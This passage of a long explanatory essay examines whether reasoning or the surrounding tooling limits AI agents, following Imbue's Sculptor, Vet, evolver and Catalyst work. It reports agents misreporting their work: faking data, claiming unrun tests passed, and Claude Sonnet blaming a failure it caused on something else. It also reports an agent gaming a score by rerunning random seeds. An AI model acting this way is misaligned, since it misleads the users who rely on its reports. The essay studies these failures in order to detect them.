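Another possible bottleneck is exploration, the ability to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves by trying things in it. The ARC Prize Foundation tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and the foundation's Greg Kamradt said it had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. So exploration in small games is no longer a bottleneck for the best models. Offices and large companies' software are much messier, and Epoch's results suggest that models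 still miss a lot there.

The case for the harness rests on examples like Bun. Willison called Sumner's rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and most of that engineering went into dividing up the work and checking it. Devin's 74.2% also supports the case, as do the gains Imbue later reported on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These examples show that a model's reasoning is only part of what makes an agent reliable, though they don't show that the harness matters more than the model. Qiu had made a similar point herself when she said that half or more of the work was making models' output dependable.

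### Scale and algorithms

Qiu had also argued that scale alone would not produce reasoning. The best public evidence for this came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code before any reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little by this measure, though almost three years separate them. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pre-training and the shift to reasoning models. His conclusion supports Qiu's view for those years.

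Since then pre-training has improved much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Raschka (2026) took the data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as confirmation that pre-training could still improve. However, the sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz noted that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison between older models.

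Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Qiu's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that the various methods of building AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. On his view, reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. The training step for the median function gives this view some support, because it can only reward a solution the model already has some chance of writing.

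A fall in pre-training loss doesn't show whether the cause was more compute, better data or a better algorithm. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss also doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan still called loss "an excellent research tool", because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The loss curve can therefore show how far pre-training has come, but not how much of an agent's ability comes from pre-training.

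Better reasoning also depends on scale. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought both use a lot of compute. Examples generated by reasoning models can be used to pre-train the next model and may lower its loss. Companies also need compute for the experiments they run to find better training methods.

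## Imbue's move to tools that check code, 2024 to 2026

From the summer of 2024, Qiu talked less about making models reason and more about checking what they produce and keeping people in control of it. Imbue's *Reinventing AI agents* (2024) summarizes her August interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent about AI systems that write and verify code. "Imbue is all about directly empowering people," she said, meaning that people should know how to adapt a tool to their own needs. NVIDIA's *Imbue’s Kanjun Qiu Shares Insights on How to Build Smarter AI Agents* summarizes a December 2024 podcast interview in which she still described how Imbue built reasoning into its products. But the company was now using fine-tuning and other training after pre-training to improve verification (checking whether a model's output is correct).

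### From reasoning to trust

Qiu explained the change most fully in February 2025, in Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human-centered*. Imbue had first imagined a general agent that would take over tasks on a person's computer. It found that people struggled to use one because they didn't know what they could safely hand over. "The core issue is trust," she said. Programmers usually come to trust code by reading or testing it. Reading a model's code in detail is tedious, so Imbue was researching ways to verify code without reading all of it. She also said "autonomy is not the goal". She wanted software that people could shape like clay while the AI worked on it.

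A less accurate agent can be easier to trust in this sense. Suppose one agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right but gives no hint of which ten it got wrong, so a careful user has to check all 100. A second agent gets only 80 right but flags 25 results as doubtful, including all 20 of its failures, so its user has to check only those 25. For many jobs the second agent is more useful, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

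In 2023 Qiu would have counted the second agent's advantage as reasoning, because her definition included knowing how certain you are. By 2025 she treated that advantage as something a separate tool could supply.

Her other reason for the change was political. In *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, Qiu (2025) wrote that Imbue had at first assumed agents would spread power widely by automating people's computer work. It came to worry that whoever builds an agent controls decisions about its users' lives, and might use it to steer them toward sponsored products. So she wanted people to make and control their own AI tools. That October, she told The Verge's podcast Decoder that people affected by software should be able to see how it makes decisions and change them. Imbue published the interview as *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025).

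Better reasoning would not solve this problem, because an agent that works for an advertiser becomes more dangerous to its user as it reasons better.

Qiu does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether she still considers reasoning the primary blocker. She did not bring it up on Decoder, and in her essay she gave a more practical reason why AI coding tools disappoint. They struggle to fix bugs without creating new ones because they rarely follow the practices human engineers have developed for testing software and managing changes. This fits her 2023 estimate that dependability was at least half of the work, but she had shifted her emphasis to dependability.

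### Training fewer models

When Imbue relaunched its main product in autumn 2025, Albrecht announced it in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News under the username thejash. A reader asked whether this was a pivot, since Imbue had raised a huge fund to train models. Albrecht replied that the company had focused more on agents that code than on training models from scratch, "because there were so many good open source models released since then". He added that Imbue had trained "a bunch of our own models" since 2023 and would say more about them later.

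So Imbue made large-scale training less central to its plans, but it does not seem to have announced that it stopped. As of May 2026, Imbue's list of its own posts included no newly pre-trained model after the 70-billion-parameter one of June 2024.

Albrecht had made a more general argument for this strategy in a June 2025 talk, *Beyond the Prototype* (Albrecht, 2025). He advised developers not to work on weaknesses that all coding agents share, such as high cost or trouble with very long inputs. He expected better models and agents to remove most of these within three to 24 months, and compared fixing them yourself to building your own database. He did not list reasoning among them. Still, Imbue was now mostly leaving others to improve the underlying model, which two years earlier it had considered its own job.

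### What Sculptor and Vet check

Albrecht instead chose the problem "what is wrong with this diff?" A diff lists the lines that a change adds to or removes from a program. If an agent reports that it has added 59 lines, the programmer can either read them all or accept them unread. Imbue wanted a second AI system to look for specific defects first.

Imbue's *Sculptor* (April 2025) introduced the first version of this tool. Sculptor looked for missing tests, values fixed in the code that should be adjustable, memory leaks, and race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The user could then start several agents at once, each trying to fix one problem in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy where mistakes do no damage). The user could look at each fix before accepting it. Teams could also add their own checks as commands or as plain instructions to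 a model, such as "make sure error messages are informative".

Old programs often contain hundreds of small faults, and an agent that tried to fix them all would lose track of its task. Albrecht explained that Sculptor therefore recorded the known faults before the agent started and compared them with the faults afterwards, so the agent only had to avoid adding new ones. He spent little time on repair, because he had found agents can often fix a problem once someone tells them exactly what it is. If one failed, he suggested trying a hundred times with different agents, but he gave no success rate for this.

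The version Imbue launched in autumn 2025 was an interface for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It let a programmer run several copies of Claude at once, each in its own sandboxed container so none could delete the programmer's files. Code checking became an experimental feature called Suggestions. In the comments on thejash's post, Qiu said the feature caught bugs and "times when Claude lies to you", and that verifying agents' code remained the main difference between Imbue's plans and a competitor's.

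The launch went better than the company expected, but it exhausted the founders. In *A more radical Imbue*, which Imbue (2026) published in January, Albrecht recalled months of late nights and bug fixes during which he and Qiu became disillusioned with their company. He wanted employees to propose and run smaller open-source projects instead of working on one main product.

Sculptor survived as one of these projects, and anyone can now use and modify its code for free. Its product page, *Sculptor*, lists five Claude models that work with it by default and experimental support for other companies' models. Sculptor comes with prepared sets of instructions for common jobs. With one set, the agent questions the user and writes a specification before it writes any code. With another, it asks about a bug's symptoms, writes a test that fails because of the bug, and changes the code until the test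 passes.

Imbue originally planned to teach habits such as asking questions through training data. Here it gets some of them by telling another company's model to follow a procedure. This approach probably works only because newer models are good enough to follow the procedure, so it doesn't show that the original plan was unnecessary.

In March 2026 Imbue released Vet, which had started as the checking component of Sculptor. Laack (2026) explained in *Vet* that an agent may, for example, quietly substitute made-up data when it can't get real data, or report that its tests passed when it never ran them. The finished code may show no sign of either, so Vet reads the agent's conversation with its user as well as the diff, and looks for places where the agent's work doesn't match the request or what the agent said it did.

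The product page for Imbue's Vet lists 34 built-in guides to particular kinds of fault. Imbue tuned Vet to raise few false alarms, so it misses more real problems. Like Sculptor, Vet has no model of its own and runs on one from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another provider, or on a model on the user's computer. The quality of Vet's checks is therefore limited by the reasoning of the model the user picks.

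### Whether checking improves code

Imbue tested this approach and reported disappointing results in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). The researchers chose 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems taken from real software projects, and used subsets of them for different experiments. One agent wrote a solution, either Vet or Anthropic's review tool commented on it, and a third agent revised the code in response. Hidden tests scored the code before and after the revision. On average, the review made no statistically significant difference, and in more than 70% of trials the score did not change.

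A review can be useful even when the score doesn't change. In one case, Vet found that a program repeated its setup every time because it never recorded that the setup was finished. The agent fixed this, but no test covered it. In another case, a bug had made the original solution fail one of its 23 tests, and reviewers' comments led to a fix with all four combinations of model and review format.

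The failures are better evidence of what limits agents. Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way a web browser reads colors, and Vet flagged only the need for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which Opus had got right. Sonnet then ran the tests and, when one failed, reported that the failure was "unrelated to our changes", although its own change had caused it.

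The checking worked here, because a test failed and the agent saw it. Sonnet couldn't connect the failure with its own edit, which takes reasoning. But a simple rule could also have prevented the damage. The software could have compared the test results before and after the revision, as Sculptor did with known faults, and rejected Sonnet's version.

Imbue found the same mixture when it varied how much detail the reviewer gave. It counted the lines that each model changed on average, across 64 trials:

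| Model making the revisions | Full review | Summary of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 11 lines | 9 lines |
| Claude Sonnet | 46 lines | 19 lines |

In the worst example, Sonnet read a full review of a solution that passed 16 of 17 tests. It rewrote parts of eight files, and only eight tests still passed. When Sonnet got only the summary, it changed four lines and broke nothing.

Using Opus for the revisions largely avoided the problem. Telling Sonnet to address only the issues it was confident about also largely avoided it and ended Sonnet's worst failures. Either a better model or better instructions was enough, so this experiment doesn't favor one explanation of the bottleneck over the other.

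### Searching for better programs

Imbue got much larger gains from the Darwinian Evolver, a tool it had built to improve Vet. Vet consists of several prompts and the code that connects them, and a change that helped with one kind of bug often made Vet worse at another. Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* (2026) describes how the Evolver searches for improvements automatically. It can work on almost any program or text that a model can revise and a computer can score at least roughly. Imbue adapted the idea from Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

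In February 2026 Imbue applied it to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically two to five, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to new grids. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes the search, in which every candidate rule is a short Python program:

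1. The search starts with a program that returns each grid unchanged.
2. The evolver picks a parent from the programs it has kept so far. Better programs are more likely to be picked, but even bad ones have some chance.
3. A language model sees the puzzle, the parent's code, and the cells the parent got wrong. It describes the rule in words and then writes a revised program. Sometimes the evolver asks for a small correction and sometimes for a completely new idea, and a quarter of the time it asks the model to combine three parents.
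4. The evolver runs the new program and discards it if it produces the same grids as before. Otherwise it scores the program and keeps it as a possible parent.
5. The search ends when two programs score high enough, or after 16 rounds. ARC-AGI-2 allows two answers per grid, so the evolver submits the two best that differ.

The choice of parent in step 2 depends on a formula that turns each program's score f into a weight:

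s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(f − m)))

In this formula, m is a midpoint that rises as the programs improve, and k sets how strongly the weights favor higher scores. With k = 10 and m = 0.7, a program that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 0.88 and one that scores 0.5 gets 0.12, so the search picks the better one about seven times as often. The evolver also lowers a program's weight each time it revises it, which keeps the search from focusing on only one idea.

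Scoring is harder than it looks, because many different programs can fit all the examples and still fail on the new grids. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line, but the lines in the new grids are yellow and green. A program that searches for red cells gets every example right and every answer wrong. Imbue therefore combined three scores:

total = 0.90 × correctness + 0.07 × transfer + 0.03 × simplicity

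Correctness measures how well the program reproduces the examples. For transfer, a reasoning model judges, without being given the answers, whether the program will also work on the new grids. Simplicity is higher for short programs with few fixed numbers and colors.

Suppose two programs fit every example. The first looks only for red lines and scores 0.2 on transfer and 0.3 on simplicity. The second looks for a line of any color and scores 0.9 and 0.8.

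- First program: 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.923
- Second program: 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.987

These two programs are equally correct, so the choice between them depends mostly on the model's opinion of how well each would transfer. Even this automatic check depends partly on a model's reasoning.

Imbue ran the same search with three models:

| Model | Alone | With the evolver | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | Cost per task |
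|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 59% | $8.71 |

Since each model stayed the same, the gains came from the search and checking around it. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored as well with the evolver as Gemini 3 Flash did without it. This is strong evidence that a model's score on a reasoning test depends partly on the software around it.

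Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the fewest points, as Imbue expected, because it was already close to the maximum. But the evolver removed the largest share of Gemini's failures, 59%, compared with only 25% of Kimi's. A better model writes better revisions and judges them better, so the search doesn't simply make up for weak reasoning.

The choice of model also mattered more than the evolver. Gemini 3 Flash with the evolver scored 61.4%, far below the 88.1% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached without it. This fits Qiu's original emphasis on the model, but it is not a clean test of her claim because the two models probably differ in more than reasoning.

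These scores are for the public puzzles. The official ranking uses a separate set that is not fully public, and Imbue could not get a result on it because the organizers had paused evaluating outside submissions. Models may have seen some of the public puzzles in training, which could raise their scores both with and without the evolver. Imbue also didn't report how each model would have scored if the same money had been spent on many independent attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from evolution and how much from extra computation.

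### Misreading experiments

ARC-AGI-2 suits this kind of search because a computer can instantly compare a program's output with the examples. In research, an agent also has to decide what a result means. Imbue's *Automating AI model research with evolution* (July 2026) introduced Catalyst, an open-source research tool, and described how badly models can interpret results.

Imbue had seen models conclude that a graph supported their hypothesis when a person could see that it did not, or that the experiment was faulty. It also found that models often failed to revise earlier conclusions. In 2023, Imbue had counted making and discarding hypotheses, and knowing when to change approach, as part of reasoning, so these are reasoning failures by its own definition. The company didn't say how often they happened, so its account shows that good models still make these errors, but not how much the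 errors hold agents back.

One failure occurred on a task devised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which Imbue had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. The score measured how well the small model then predicted new text. After many experiments, an agent working alone concluded that it had tried every promising idea. It then kept running the same setup with different random numbers to get a better score by chance, and called this "the only record-advancing action".

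Catalyst uses the same model but maintains several competing interpretations of the experiments. In most rounds, agents working from different interpretations each propose an experiment. Catalyst runs the most promising ones and gives the results to agents working from several of the interpretations. In every tenth round of this test, the agents summarize their current beliefs, and Catalyst has some of them start an alternative explanation of the same data. The agents then have to write an improved training script based on each updated or new interpretation. Catalyst runs the scripts and favors interpretations that lead to good results or open new directions.

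This version was still finding improvements when Imbue stopped it after 340 experiments. It clearly beat the same system with the evolutionary parts switched off. According to Imbue, it improved the small model about three times as much as an ordinary research agent had. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since Catalyst has several agents interpret each result.

Claude still defended its own hypotheses in Catalyst, but the habit did less harm because Catalyst kept rival hypotheses under consideration and tested each by its results. That works when a program can measure success, as it can for a training script. Imbue said it was extending Catalyst to look for explanations as well, but many scientific questions have no such measure. The answers to those questions depend much more on how well the models can judge evidence.
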